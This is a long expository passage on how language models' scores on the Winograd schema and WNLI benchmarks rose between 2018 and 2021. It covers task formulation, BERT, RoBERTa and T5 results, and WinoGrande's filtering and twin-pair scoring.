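In June 2018, four months before BERT, Trinh and Le's *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* used language models directly to resolve pronouns. The models predicted each word of a text from the words before it and were trained without labelled schemas. To resolve "it" in the trophy sentence, Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chose the sentence to which the model assigned the higher probability.

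They scored the sentences in two ways. If the pronoun is word *k* of a sentence of *n* words, and *c* is a candidate, then

full score(*c*) = P(*w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *c*, *w*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*n*</sub>)

partial score(*c*) = P(*w*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*n*</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *c*)

The full score is the probability of the whole sentence, including the candidate. This favours common words, so a model may choose the suitcase just because "trophy" is rare. The partial score is the probability of only the rest of the sentence, "is too big", given the candidate.

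| System | Accuracy on WSC273 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| Best earlier system | 52.8% |
| One word-level model, full score | 53.8% |
| One word-level model, partial score | 56.4% |
| Ten models combined | 61.5% |
| One model trained on selected stories | 62.6% |
| Fourteen models combined | 63.7% |

Random guessing on 273 questions produces scores with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The 56.4% is about two standard deviations above chance and the 63.7% is more than four, so the combined models had clearly learned something relevant to the task.

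The best figures are slightly inflated because Trinh and Le chose training text with the test in view. For the "selected stories", they searched a huge collection of web pages for the documents that shared the most words and phrases with the test questions, and trained on the top 0.1%, nearly a million documents. The selection did not use the answers, and even the closest document scored only 0.08 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. Without the selected stories, their best result was 61.5%.

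They also claimed that their system had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", because it often detected the word that decides the answer, such as "big". For each word, they divided its probability under the correct candidate by its probability under the wrong one, then looked at the two words with the highest ratios. In the schemas whose deciding word comes after the pronoun, that word was one of the two in 97 of 133 correctly answered cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there may be very few words to choose from. Only three words follow the pronoun in the trophy sentence, so picking two at random would include "big" two times out of three.

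Saba (2018) argued in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* that no method of this kind could work. A model that had learned a trophy may be too big for a suitcase could not apply this to a laptop and a bag, so it would have to learn tens of millions of combinations separately. Changing "because" to "although" can switch what the pronoun refers to, but in Saba's view it barely changes the probabilities. Sometimes the referent isn't in the text, as when Dave wants to be a guitarist because "it" is a great-sounding instrument.

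The last objection describes a real limit of the method, but it doesn't apply to Winograd schemas, which always name both candidates. The other two are predictions about what language models will do, which Saba did not test. If both were entirely right, it would be hard to explain how the models got 61.5% on schemas they had not trained on.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in early 2019, did better with the same basic method. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe training it on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They avoided choosing text to suit a particular test, and gave Trinh and Le's story collection as an example of that approach. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the large BERT, and scored 70.7% on WSC273 without fine-tuning.

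By early 2019 language models could resolve a fair number of Winograd pronouns, though they were still more than twenty points behind Bender's online workers. This was a real weakness, but "blind spot" is too strong a term for it. WNLI's flat scores made it look as if the models could not resolve these pronouns at all.

These results are not directly comparable with WNLI, because WNLI's test items come from fiction and often have more than two candidates. The closest match is the set of 60 pronoun problems from the 2016 contest, on which Trinh and Le got 70% by combining five models. If a system resolved 70% of WNLI's roughly 51 test pronouns and answered "entailment" only for its chosen candidate, it would get about 15 pronouns wrong and score about 79%. A system that resolved 60%, as their best single model did on the contest problems, would score about 72%.

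These projections are rough. Sixty problems is a small sample, and Trinh and Le used the full score there because it happened to do better than the partial score. But anything over half would beat the baseline. A system that could have scored above 65.1 on WNLI probably existed before BERT, provided someone had grouped the test items by sentence and compared the candidates, but no entry beat the baseline until June 2019.

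### Leaving WNLI out

BERT's eight-task table set a pattern that some researchers still follow. The table summarising GLUE in *ElaLoRA* (2025), a paper on more efficient ways to fine-tune large models, lists eight tasks without mentioning the ninth.

The fault in WNLI's development set is a stronger reason to leave the task out than fairness to GPT. It matters most to papers that report development scores because they can't score the test set themselves. Leaving WNLI out is sensible for those papers, but it means a "GLUE average" can cover either eight tasks or nine, and that choice changes BERT's average by almost two points.

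Some papers still include WNLI. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025), which changes how BERT combines information from its layers, has it among its nine tasks. *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on language models that fit into two megabytes of memory, also includes it. *EmbBERT* uses GLUE's development sets as its test sets throughout, because the official test labels are not public. Its WNLI scores therefore come from the 71 items on which networks that had memorised the training set got as few as 7 right.

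## How the score rose from 65 to 90, and why, 2019 to 2020

The first system to beat WNLI's majority-class baseline used BERT, the same network whose leaderboard entry had predicted "not entailment" for every example. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (May 2019), Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues dropped the premise-and-hypothesis format and returned to the original question of which noun the pronoun stands for.

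They replaced the pronoun with a blank and used BERT to score each candidate for filling it. In "The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because ___ was too large", BERT assigns a probability to "the trophy" and to "the suitcase", and the more probable candidate is the answer. If a candidate consists of several word pieces, the sentence has one blank per piece, and the candidate's score is the average of the pieces' log-probabilities.

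BERT was pretrained on this task, so the method doesn't need the extra layer that ordinary fine-tuning trains from scratch, and BERT can give a sensible answer before any fine-tuning.

Kocijan and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on sentences with known answers. For a sentence *s* with correct candidate *c*<sub>1</sub> and wrong candidate *c*<sub>2</sub>, the loss is

*L* = −log P(*c*<sub>1</sub> | *s*) + α × max(0, log P(*c*<sub>2</sub> | *s*) − log P(*c*<sub>1</sub> | *s*) + β)

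The first term of the loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct candidate a low probability. The second is a margin loss, which is zero once the correct candidate is more probable than the wrong one by a set margin. The researchers tried several settings and chose α = 20 and β = 0.2, so the correct candidate has to be about 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one. Suppose BERT gives the correct candidate a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.2. The margin is met, and the loss is 1.2. If the probabilities are reversed, the loss is 13.7, of which 12.1 comes from the second term. Training therefore concentrates on sentences where the wrong candidate is more probable than the correct one, or nearly as probable.

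One of the two sources of training sentences was the DPR dataset, which Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng published in 2012. Its 1,886 sentences look like Winograd schemas but follow looser rules, so many are easier. Kocijan and colleagues, who call the dataset WSCR, trained on its 1,322 training sentences, minus six that also appear in WSC273. They used the dataset's other 564 sentences to choose settings, which let them avoid WNLI's misleading development set.

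They built the other set, MaskedWiki, with a program that searched English Wikipedia for passages that use the same noun twice, blanked out the second use, and offered the other nouns in the passage as wrong answers. This produced about 130 million examples, from which they kept a random 2.4 million. They checked 200 by hand and judged 45% hard, 45.5% easy, 8.5% unsolvable and 1% garbled. In one easy example, the choice is whether a voice belongs to Lady Gaga or to "syncopation". In one they judged unsolvable, Palmer and Crenshaw used the same model of putter and one man's was nicknamed "Little Ben", though a reader who knows that Crenshaw's first name is Ben could make a good guess.

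These are their results, in percent:

| Network | Fine-tuned on | WSC273 | WNLI test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | nothing | 61.9 | 65.8 |
| BERT-large | MaskedWiki | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| BERT-large | DPR | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| BERT-large | MaskedWiki, then DPR | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| BERT-base | nothing | 56.4 | 63.0 |
| BERT-base | DPR | 62.3 | 70.5 |

Most of the improvement on WSC273 came from about 1,300 DPR sentences. The 2.4 million Wikipedia examples made no difference there on their own and added only three correct answers when combined with DPR. They look more useful on WNLI, but the difference between 65.8 and 71.2 is only eight items.

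DPR sentences also come in pairs, like Winograd schemas, which may be part of why they helped. Kocijan and colleagues started with two copies of the MaskedWiki version of BERT, then trained one on half of DPR with the pairs intact and the other on one sentence from every pair. The first scored 70.3% on WSC273 and the second 66.3%. The difference of eleven sentences could be chance, but two nearly identical sentences with different answers would plausibly train a network to attend to the word that changes.

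### Why 65.8 is not the same as 65.1

Untuned BERT-large classified 96 WNLI items correctly, one more than a program that always outputs "not entailment". Unlike that program, BERT could wrongly output "entailment", because it did so whenever the noun in the hypothesis scored higher than the other nouns in the sentence.

The fair comparison for a system that ranks candidates is a random choice among them. If there are *k* candidates, a random choice accepts any given one with probability 1/*k*. It is right on a "not entailment" item when it rejects the candidate and on an "entailment" item when it accepts it, so its expected score is

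0.651 × (1 − 1/*k*) + 0.349 × 1/*k*

| Candidates | Expected score from random choice |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 55.0% |
| 5 | 59.1% |
| 10 | 62.1% |

The score approaches 65.1% as *k* grows, because a program choosing among many nouns rarely picks the noun in the hypothesis. With three candidates, 65.8% is nearly 11 points better than chance. With ten candidates, it is under four points better, which is about one standard error on 146 items.

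It is hard to know which row applies. WNLI doesn't list the candidates, so Kocijan and colleagues used a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels nouns and verbs, to find every other noun in the premise. Some of these nouns are probably not candidates in any WNLI hypothesis. If BERT picks one of them, it rejects all of WNLI's own candidates and gets one item wrong instead of two. The best system made 37 errors, which suggests that this happened, because a program that accepts exactly one of WNLI's candidates for each pronoun would make an even number of errors.

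The evidence that untuned BERT could resolve some pronouns is stronger on WSC273, where its score of 61.9% is almost four standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. This helps explain the flat scores, since BERT already had some of the knowledge needed but the usual fine-tuning had not connected it to the labels.

### From 75 to 89 with the same pretrained network

In July 2019 a group at Microsoft got to 89.0% with BERT-large. He, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning*, combined the blank-filling method with another way of comparing candidates. The second method leaves the pronoun in place. It takes the lists of numbers by which BERT represents the pronoun and the candidate in context, and computes how well they match. The final score for a candidate *C* in a sentence *S* is the average of the two:

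score(*C*, *S*) = ½ × [P<sub>blank</sub>(*C* | *S*) + P<sub>match</sub>(*C*, *S*)]

The training loss has one term for each part of the network and a third that penalises the network when the correct candidate's combined score is not higher than the wrong candidate's. Pengcheng He and colleagues trained the network only on DPR and used the 705 public WNLI items to check it.

A single trained network scored 83.6% on the WNLI test set. The score rose to 89.0% with a majority vote over predictions saved after each of the last six passes through the training data. For comparison, the paper lists 71.9% for Kocijan's best system, presumably from an earlier version of that paper. Removing either part of the hybrid, or the third loss term, lowered accuracy on the public WNLI items by two to three points.

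He and colleagues also recovered the candidates in a different way. In their worked example, a cookstove is warming a kitchen "and the lamplight made it seem even warmer". WNLI turns this premise into three separate items, with the cookstove, the kitchen and the lamplight as candidates for "it". They recombined the three into one multiple-choice question, so that a program has the full list of candidates and the constraint that only one is right.

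If the system chose one candidate for each of roughly 51 pronouns, each wrong choice produced two errors. Its score of 83.6%, or 24 errors, would then mean 12 wrong choices and about 76% of pronouns resolved correctly. The same system scored 75.1% on the original Winograd schemas. So it was probably about as good at WNLI's pronouns as at the schemas, and its WNLI score is higher because rejecting a wrong candidate also earns credit. On the same assumption, the 89.0% score means 8 wrong choices, or about 84% of pronouns resolved correctly.

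This is the clearest evidence that the rise did not require a better pretrained model. He and colleagues started from the BERT-large model that Google had published in 2018. BERT had scored 65.1 on the leaderboard, and the same pretrained network reached 89.0 when they changed the question, added about 1,300 training sentences and used a vote.

### RoBERTa and the July leaderboard

RoBERTa, from Facebook AI and the University of Washington, reached the same 89.0% with a different method. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's basic design and its blank-filling task but trained the model for longer on about ten times as much text, 160 gigabytes instead of 16. They dropped BERT's other training task, judging whether one passage follows another. The training text included the 31-gigabyte story collection that Trinh and Le had picked for its resemblance to Winograd schemas.

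"RoBERTa: A Robustly Optimized BERT Pretraining Approach" reported that WNLI's NLI format was "challenging to work with". The researchers instead used a version of the data from SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, which marks the pronoun and one candidate noun in each sentence. They used spaCy, a language-processing program, to find other noun phrases in the sentence to serve as wrong answers, and fine-tuned RoBERTa with Kocijan's margin loss. This method only works if the correct noun is known, so they discarded every training example whose marked noun was wrong. That removed more than half of the 554 examples, leaving fewer than 277 for fine-tuning.

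The training was unreliable. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the team's instructions under the title *RoBERTa (large) fine-tuned on Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) data*. They say that results varied a lot, and that for the GLUE and SuperGLUE entries the team ran the training about 100 times with different settings and random starting points, then combined the best seven networks. They also describe a simpler loss that worked slightly better, with 92.3% on SuperGLUE's development set against about 90% for the margin loss:

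*L* = −log [P(*c*<sub>1</sub> | *s*) / (P(*c*<sub>1</sub> | *s*) + P(*c*<sub>2</sub> | *s*) + … + P(*c*<sub>*k*</sub> | *s*))]

This loss is again the penalty −log *p*, but *p* is now the correct candidate's share of the probability given to all the candidates. It has no α or β to tune. The development set of 104 sentences is too small to distinguish the two losses reliably, since 92.3% is 96 correct and 90% is about 94.

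The table below shows the top of the GLUE leaderboard on 25 July 2019. The first two number columns are figures that Liu, Ott and colleagues copied from the site, with the human scores added. The other two were calculated using the site's scoring method.

| System | WNLI | GLUE average | Average if WNLI were 65.1 | Average of the other eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 89.0 | 88.5 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
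| XLNet | 90.4 | 88.4 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| MT-DNN | 89.0 | 87.6 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| ALICE | 80.8 | 86.3 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| People | 95.9 | 87.1 | | 85.9 |

MT-DNN is a Microsoft system that trains one BERT-based network on several tasks. The hybrid model almost certainly produced MT-DNN's WNLI answers, because both scored 89.0 and He and colleagues released their code as part of the MT-DNN project. An earlier MT-DNN entry had not beaten the baseline.

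XLNet learns by predicting the words of a text in many different orders. By late October its score had risen to 92.5% (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019, *XLNet*), with three more items correct than in July.

### How WNLI put GLUE's average above the human score

Raising WNLI from 65.1 to 89.0 adds 23.9 / 9, or about 2.7 points, to GLUE's nine-task average. Without those points, RoBERTa would have scored 85.8 instead of 88.5, and RoBERTa, XLNet and MT-DNN would all have been below the human score of 87.1.

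Back in May, the best entry had an average of 83.9. RoBERTa was 4.6 points higher by late July, and well over half of that improvement came from WNLI's 146 test items. (A new way of handling QNLI, which turned it into a ranking task, supplied some of the rest.)

On the other eight GLUE tasks, the best entry had already matched human performance in May, and all four systems in the table were ahead in July. The date on which machines "passed" people on GLUE as a whole therefore depends heavily on how one treats WNLI. It is May if one leaves the task out and July if one includes the new scores, and it would have been later if everyone had kept submitting the constant answer.

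XLNet's average score became a reason to replace GLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *SuperGLUE* that this score, 88.4, was 1.3 points above the human average, and they concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress. If XLNet had scored 65.1 on WNLI, its average would have been 1.5 points below the human average. Its scores on the other eight tasks would still have made a decent case for a harder test.

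The small test set limits what can be concluded from the order of the top systems. For a true accuracy of 89%, the standard error would be 2.6 percentage points if the 146 items were independent. But items that share a pronoun are not independent, and treating the 51 pronouns as the sample gives a standard error of about 3.6 points.

The rise from 65 to 90 is far too large to be luck. XLNet's lead over RoBERTa on WNLI could be, since it is only two items, perhaps involving a single pronoun. Two items are worth 0.15 points on the overall average, more than RoBERTa's overall lead of 0.1 over XLNet, so one more pronoun could have changed which model ranked higher.

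By the autumn, the WNLI column also mixed entries that used special methods for the task with entries that did not. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) printed the leaderboard as of 25 September, with BERT-base at 65.1 and RoBERTa at 89.0. They noted in an appendix that WNLI needs "additional tricks", and used RoBERTa's for their own RoBERTa entry but left their BERT entry at 65.1. Kocijan and colleagues had already got 70.5% from BERT-base, and He and colleagues had got 89.0% from BERT-large, so the 24-point gap on the leaderboard could easily mislead a reader about how much better RoBERTa was at pronouns than BERT-base.

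### SuperGLUE's version of the task

SuperGLUE kept the Winograd task and fixed some of its faults. Each example is a passage with a marked pronoun and noun, and the program must determine whether the pronoun refers to that noun. In one example, Mark tells Pete lies about himself and Pete puts them in a book. This is followed by the statement that "he" should have been more truthful. The marked noun is Pete, but "he" refers to Mark, so the answer is "false".

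SuperGLUE's version of the task has 554 training examples, 104 development examples and 146 test examples. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues made sure that no sentence appears in more than one of the three sets, because such overlap had pushed WNLI's development scores below chance. The test passages still come from fiction, and always answering "false" still scores 65.1%. The test questions appear to be the same 146 as in WNLI. Zhu and colleagues matched RoBERTa's marked-up copy of the SuperGLUE test set to GLUE's, item by item, after changing the order.

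The organisers also banned systems that share information between test examples, which would rule out reassembling the list of candidate nouns from separate examples. But they still asked about one noun at a time, without listing the others.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues' BERT baseline scored 64.3% on the new task, where people scored 100%. This was slightly worse than giving the same answer every time, even though the task had a clean development set and marked the pronoun. So the bad split was not the main reason BERT failed on WNLI. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues blamed the small training set and the lack of extra data, and they credited the recent progress on WNLI to added training examples. That explanation fits Kocijan's results fairly well, but RoBERTa then scored 89.0% on the new task with less than half of the same 554 examples and no additional pronoun data.

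### Six ways of asking the same question

In 2020, Liu, Huang and two colleagues at New York University, including Samuel Bowman, tested how much of the jump came from the way teams posed the question. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, they started with the method of SuperGLUE's BERT baseline and changed it step by step into RoBERTa's. They call each combination of input, output and loss a "formalization", also known as a task formulation.

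For each of the six formulations, they trained RoBERTa 60 times on SuperGLUE's data, with randomly chosen settings and starting points, and did the same with BERT. The test scores below are for RoBERTa and combine the five best networks from each group of 60. The last column is the standard deviation of the 60 development scores.

| What the program sees and does | Test score | Spread in development |
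|---|---|---|
| Sees the original sentence with pronoun and noun marked, answers yes or no | 80 | 4 |
| Sees the sentence with the noun in the pronoun's place, answers yes or no | 67 | 5 |
| Trains the same way, but at test time picks the best-scoring of all candidates | 86 | 6 |
| Also trains on all the candidates for a sentence together | 77 | 8 |
| Also makes the candidates compete for a share of the probability in training | 77 | 7 |
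| Fills a blank with the pretrained word-prediction layer, as RoBERTa's authors did | 86 | 2 |

The second and third rows differ only in how the program turns its scores into answers. Suppose it gives the correct noun a probability of 0.4 and the wrong noun 0.1. A yes-or-no rule with a threshold of 0.5 rejects both, so it gets the correct noun wrong. A rule that picks the higher score gets both right. The scores are the same in both cases, but the second rule also uses the fact that the nouns are alternatives and one of them must be correct.

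The size of this benefit is uncertain. The table's scores differ by 19 points, but the paper's text describes a gain of 6, the gap between the first and third rows. With BERT, the same change raised the score in development by about 6 points over the first row. The change did not help on WinoGrande, a much larger collection of Winograd-like sentences written by paid workers.

The test scores also do not rise steadily down the table. The test set has 146 items, so differences of a few points mean little, and Liu, Huang and colleagues therefore put more weight on the development results. On the development set, accuracy rose by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 points for BERT between the first formulation and the last.

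The gap for RoBERTa is much smaller on the test set, at 6 points. This is probably because the old formulation can work but seldom does, and the test scores come from the five best of 60 runs. A team that did only a few runs would have seen something closer to the typical result. The final formulation gave good scores much more consistently with RoBERTa, but BERT's scores still varied widely.

Liu, Huang and colleagues had suspected that much of the rise came from how the task was formulated rather than from better reasoning, and they took these results as support. They advised benchmark makers to either supply the list of candidates or forbid its use, so that teams could not gain an advantage by finding the nouns themselves. They also asked researchers to use the same formulation when comparing models.

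### What the better models contributed

In the same experiments, RoBERTa beats BERT when both use the final formulation. If the formulation explained the whole rise in scores, the two models should score about the same.

The gains on the development set show that the two causes, formulation and pretraining, interact. Switching formulations raised RoBERTa's score by 10.6 points more than BERT's, so the old formulation had concealed a real difference between the models. Because the effect of each cause depends on the other, the rise cannot be divided into a share due to formulation and a share due to pretraining.

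The formulation also seems to matter less with plenty of training data. In *Does the Objective Matter?*, Yordanov, Camburu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 41,000 WinoGrande sentences using four different training methods. They ran each method from 20 random starting points and excluded runs that failed to learn. The average scores on WSC273 were 89.2%, 89.6%, 90.2% and 89.0%. Some of the differences are statistically significant, but the largest is 1.2 points, compared with 21 in the other study.

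All four methods compare two candidates, though, whereas the SuperGLUE baseline judges a single noun on its own. The experiment therefore doesn't test the change from judging one noun to comparing two, which seems to have mattered most. It does show that the details of the comparison hardly matter once a program compares candidates. RoBERTa scored about 90% on the original schemas, where the BERT hybrid had scored 75.1%, although the two had tied at 89.0% on WNLI. Some of the difference on the original schemas must come from the training data, since WinoGrande is about thirty times the size of DPR.

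The best evidence that the models themselves contributed to the higher score comes from T5, a family of Google networks that answer in text. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) put asterisks around the pronoun and trained T5 to write the noun that the pronoun refers to. Given the councilmen sentence with "they" marked, T5 should write "The city councilmen".

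T5 was not trained on WNLI, because WNLI's public items overlap with SuperGLUE's. It was trained instead on the SuperGLUE examples whose candidate noun was correct, and on about 1,000 examples from DPR. For the WNLI test set, a program found the pronoun in each premise by looking for the words around it in the hypothesis, then took the rest of the hypothesis as the candidate. T5 named the noun it thought the pronoun referred to, without seeing a list of candidates to compare. If its answer matched the candidate, allowing for missing words, the label was "entailment".

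Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues did this with five sizes of network:

| Parameters | WNLI | SuperGLUE's Winograd task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| 220 million | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| 770 million | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| 3 billion | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| 11 billion | 94.5 | 93.8 |

Every row uses the same formulation and fine-tuning data, yet the WNLI score rises by 25 points with network size, as much as the whole increase on the leaderboard in 2019. Other things, such as the mix of pretraining data, varied a little, but size was the main difference.

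The top row also shows the effect of formulation. The smallest T5 has about a sixth as many parameters as BERT-large and is weaker on most of GLUE, but it scored 69.2%. That is only six more items than always giving the same answer would get right, but T5 reached its score by naming nouns. With this formulation, a small model could match or slightly beat the baseline, which much larger models had failed to do for a year with the earlier one.

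The two columns also give a rough estimate of the noise. If WNLI and SuperGLUE use the same test questions, converting the format and fine-tuning again alone changed each network's score by up to three items. The largest T5 got 138 of the 146 WNLI items right, two fewer than the human score implies.

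## Whether high Winograd scores showed understanding, 2018 to 2023

By late 2019 the best programs scored about 90% on both WNLI and the original schemas. Levesque and his co-authors had argued that people resolve these pronouns with common sense, meaning everyday knowledge about objects and other people, and they expected that a program would need it too. A score of 90% did not prove that programs had common sense, because some of the sentences can be resolved in easier ways.

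### Word associations and swapped names

Levesque wanted his schemas to be Google-proof, but nobody had strictly enforced this. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, showed three people only the two candidates and the clause containing the pronoun, and asked whether the clause was strongly associated with one candidate and not at all with the other. All three said yes for 37 of the 273 sentences.

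In one of the 37, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program that counts which words occur together will pick the roof, even if it ignores the storm and the crash.

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the candidates in the 131 sentences that still make sense afterward. In one, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie "although she saw" that the other player was open. "She" refers to Emma, but when the names are swapped, it refers to Janie. A program that always picks the same name gets one of the two versions wrong.

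They reported how often a program's answer changed after the swap, which they called consistency. This is a slightly awkward measure, because a program that gets both versions wrong also counts as consistent. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), by Yu-Ping Ruan and colleagues, instead gives credit only when a program is right before and after the swap. This stricter score follows from the published figures. If *a* and *b* are the accuracies before and after the swap and *c* is the consistency, then

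right both times = (*a* + *b* + *c* − 1) / 2

because every inconsistent pair of answers contains exactly one right answer. The last column below uses this formula. The BERT figures come from Kocijan and colleagues, who ran the same tests on their own system in 2019.

| System | 37 associative sentences | Other 236 | Before swap | After swap | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's fourteen models | 83.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 53.4 | 30.5 |
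| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 91.9 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 61.8 | 46.6 |
| BERT-large, no fine-tuning | 73.0 | 60.2 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 31.3 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 75.7 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 49.6 |
| Knowledge Hunter | 50.0 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 53.8 |

Trinh and Le's models got 174 of the 273 sentences right, 37.5 more than guessing would get on average. A third of that surplus came from the 37 associative sentences. When the two candidates swapped places in a sentence, the models scored close to chance. They got both versions right in 30.5% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Much of what looked like common sense in 2018 therefore came from simpler cues, such as word associations.

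The associative sentences matter much less for the fine-tuned BERT, which scores 72.0% without them and 72.5% with them. It still gets both versions right only half the time.

The Knowledge Hunter is a rule-based program that searches the web for similar events and ignores the candidates themselves. It does best in the last column, although its accuracy on the whole collection is only 57%. Passing the swap test therefore shows that names don't affect a program's answers, but it doesn't show that the program understands the sentence.

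### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the problem went beyond individual sentences. People who write many test questions tend to reuse the same tricks without noticing, which leaves clues to the right answer, called annotation artifacts, across a whole dataset. The researchers set out to build a much larger dataset, *WINOGRANDE*, and remove such clues automatically.

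Online workers wrote the questions for WinoGrande and earned 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences. For variety, each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen article on wikiHow, a website of how-to guides, in both twins. The twins also had to share at least 70% of their words. Three other workers then tried each question. It was kept if most of them answered correctly, if they agreed that one option was clearly better, and if the words around the pronoun did not give the answer away. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed.

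Next came the filtering algorithm, AFLITE. Each question has a blank and two options, and the algorithm looks for questions whose answer is too easy to read off from the way a neural network represents them. It works like this:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 5,000 of the questions, use another 1,000 to check it, and throw all 6,000 away.
2. Run the remaining 47,000 questions through this network and save the list of numbers by which it represents each one.
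3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier on them. This is a very simple program that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts option 1 or option 2. Test it on all the other questions.
4. Do this 64 times with different random picks, and work out for each question how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, counting only those that at least 75% of the classifiers got right.
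6. Go back to step 3, and stop when a round finds fewer than 500 questions to remove or when too few are left to train on.

At 500 questions a round, the filtering takes about 70 rounds. It left 12,282 questions: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. Sakaguchi and colleagues also released about 31,000 of the rejected questions as extra training data, so the full training set has 40,938 examples and the whole collection about 44,000.

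The algorithm does not need the clues to be specified in advance. Many of the questions it rejected paired positive words with positive words and negative words with negative words. In one, a monkey loved playing with some balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a program can match them and pick the balls. In one question the algorithm kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, and the program must decide which of them had less time to get ready for school.

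It is debatable whether the monkey question is flawed. People love things because they find them exciting, and a human reader may well rely on the same fact. AFLITE can't distinguish a spurious clue from real knowledge that RoBERTa represents in a simple way.

These are the main results, in percent:

| | WinoGrande test set | WSC273 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on DPR | 58.9 | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 79.1 | 90.1 |
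| People | 94.0 | 96.5 |

RoBERTa scored a record 90.1% on the original schemas, but Sakaguchi and colleagues cautioned that such gains might partly reflect how common spurious clues are in the older tests. On their own test, the same approach scored 15 points below people. A version given only the words around the blank scored 50.0%, no better than guessing.

The 79.1% score is also biased, because the filter used RoBERTa's own representations to remove the questions that were easiest for RoBERTa. Removing those questions would lower RoBERTa's score more than other models' scores, and the drop would reveal little about what RoBERTa understood. So 90% may overestimate RoBERTa's ability, and 79% may underestimate it.

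A footnote in the paper also reports a puzzling result. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the 9,248 filtered examples, it did no better than chance on the test. When they trained it on 10,234 examples from the full training set, which included the rejected questions, it scored 74.7%. Clues that the filter had removed from the test should not have helped there, so RoBERTa evidently learned something else from the rejected questions that did.

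### How far WinoGrande meets Levesque's conditions

Kocijan and colleagues argue in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that many of the filtered questions are not Winograd schemas. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. Word association is enough to answer it, because "anxiety" and "nerves" so often appear together. In another, the waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because either the tables or the tablecloths "were square", and the sentence has already described the tablecloths as square. A third, about a duel with a knife instead of a gun, is hard to follow even after several readings.

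The filter also introduced a weakness by often removing one twin and keeping the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues said about a third of the questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. As with WNLI's test set, when a sentence's twin is missing, nothing prevents a model from getting the sentence right with a simple rule.

WinoGrande was difficult for language models only briefly. By 2021 UNICORN, a T5 network trained on several collections of commonsense questions, scored about 91% on it. Kocijan and colleagues did not think the models' common sense had improved much over that period.

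### Scoring twins together

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Back to Square One* that researchers had been losing much of the benefit of twins by scoring each sentence separately. They proposed giving a point only when a program gets both twins right.

A rule that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the first noun, gets one sentence right in every pair, so it scores 50% by item but 0% by pair. A program that guesses at random averages 50% by item and 25% by pair. A program with an independent 90% chance of being right on each sentence gets both right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

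Elazar and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on the 136 twin pairs in WSC273. It answered 89.7% of individual items correctly, and both items correctly in 79.4% of pairs. Most of this ten-point drop is expected from scoring by pair, since independent errors at the same item accuracy would give 80.5%.

The two percentages imply that RoBERTa got both twins right in 108 pairs, exactly one right in the other 28, and never both wrong. In each of those 28 pairs it gave the same noun for both sentences, so the changed word made no difference to its answer. Luck can't explain many of the 108 pairs in which its answer changed correctly, because a program whose answers changed at random would get both twins wrong about as often as it got both right.

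RoBERTa responded to the changed word in about four schemas out of five, but it could have done this by association, as with "repaired" and the roof. To check, Elazar and colleagues made the sentences nonsensical in two ways. One version deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". RoBERTa still had the two nouns as answer options, but no information about how they were related. If the data had no clues, it should have done no better than guessing.

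| What RoBERTa reads | WSC273, by item | WSC273, by pair | WinoGrande, by item | WinoGrande, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| Sentence without the two nouns | 60.7 | 40.4 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
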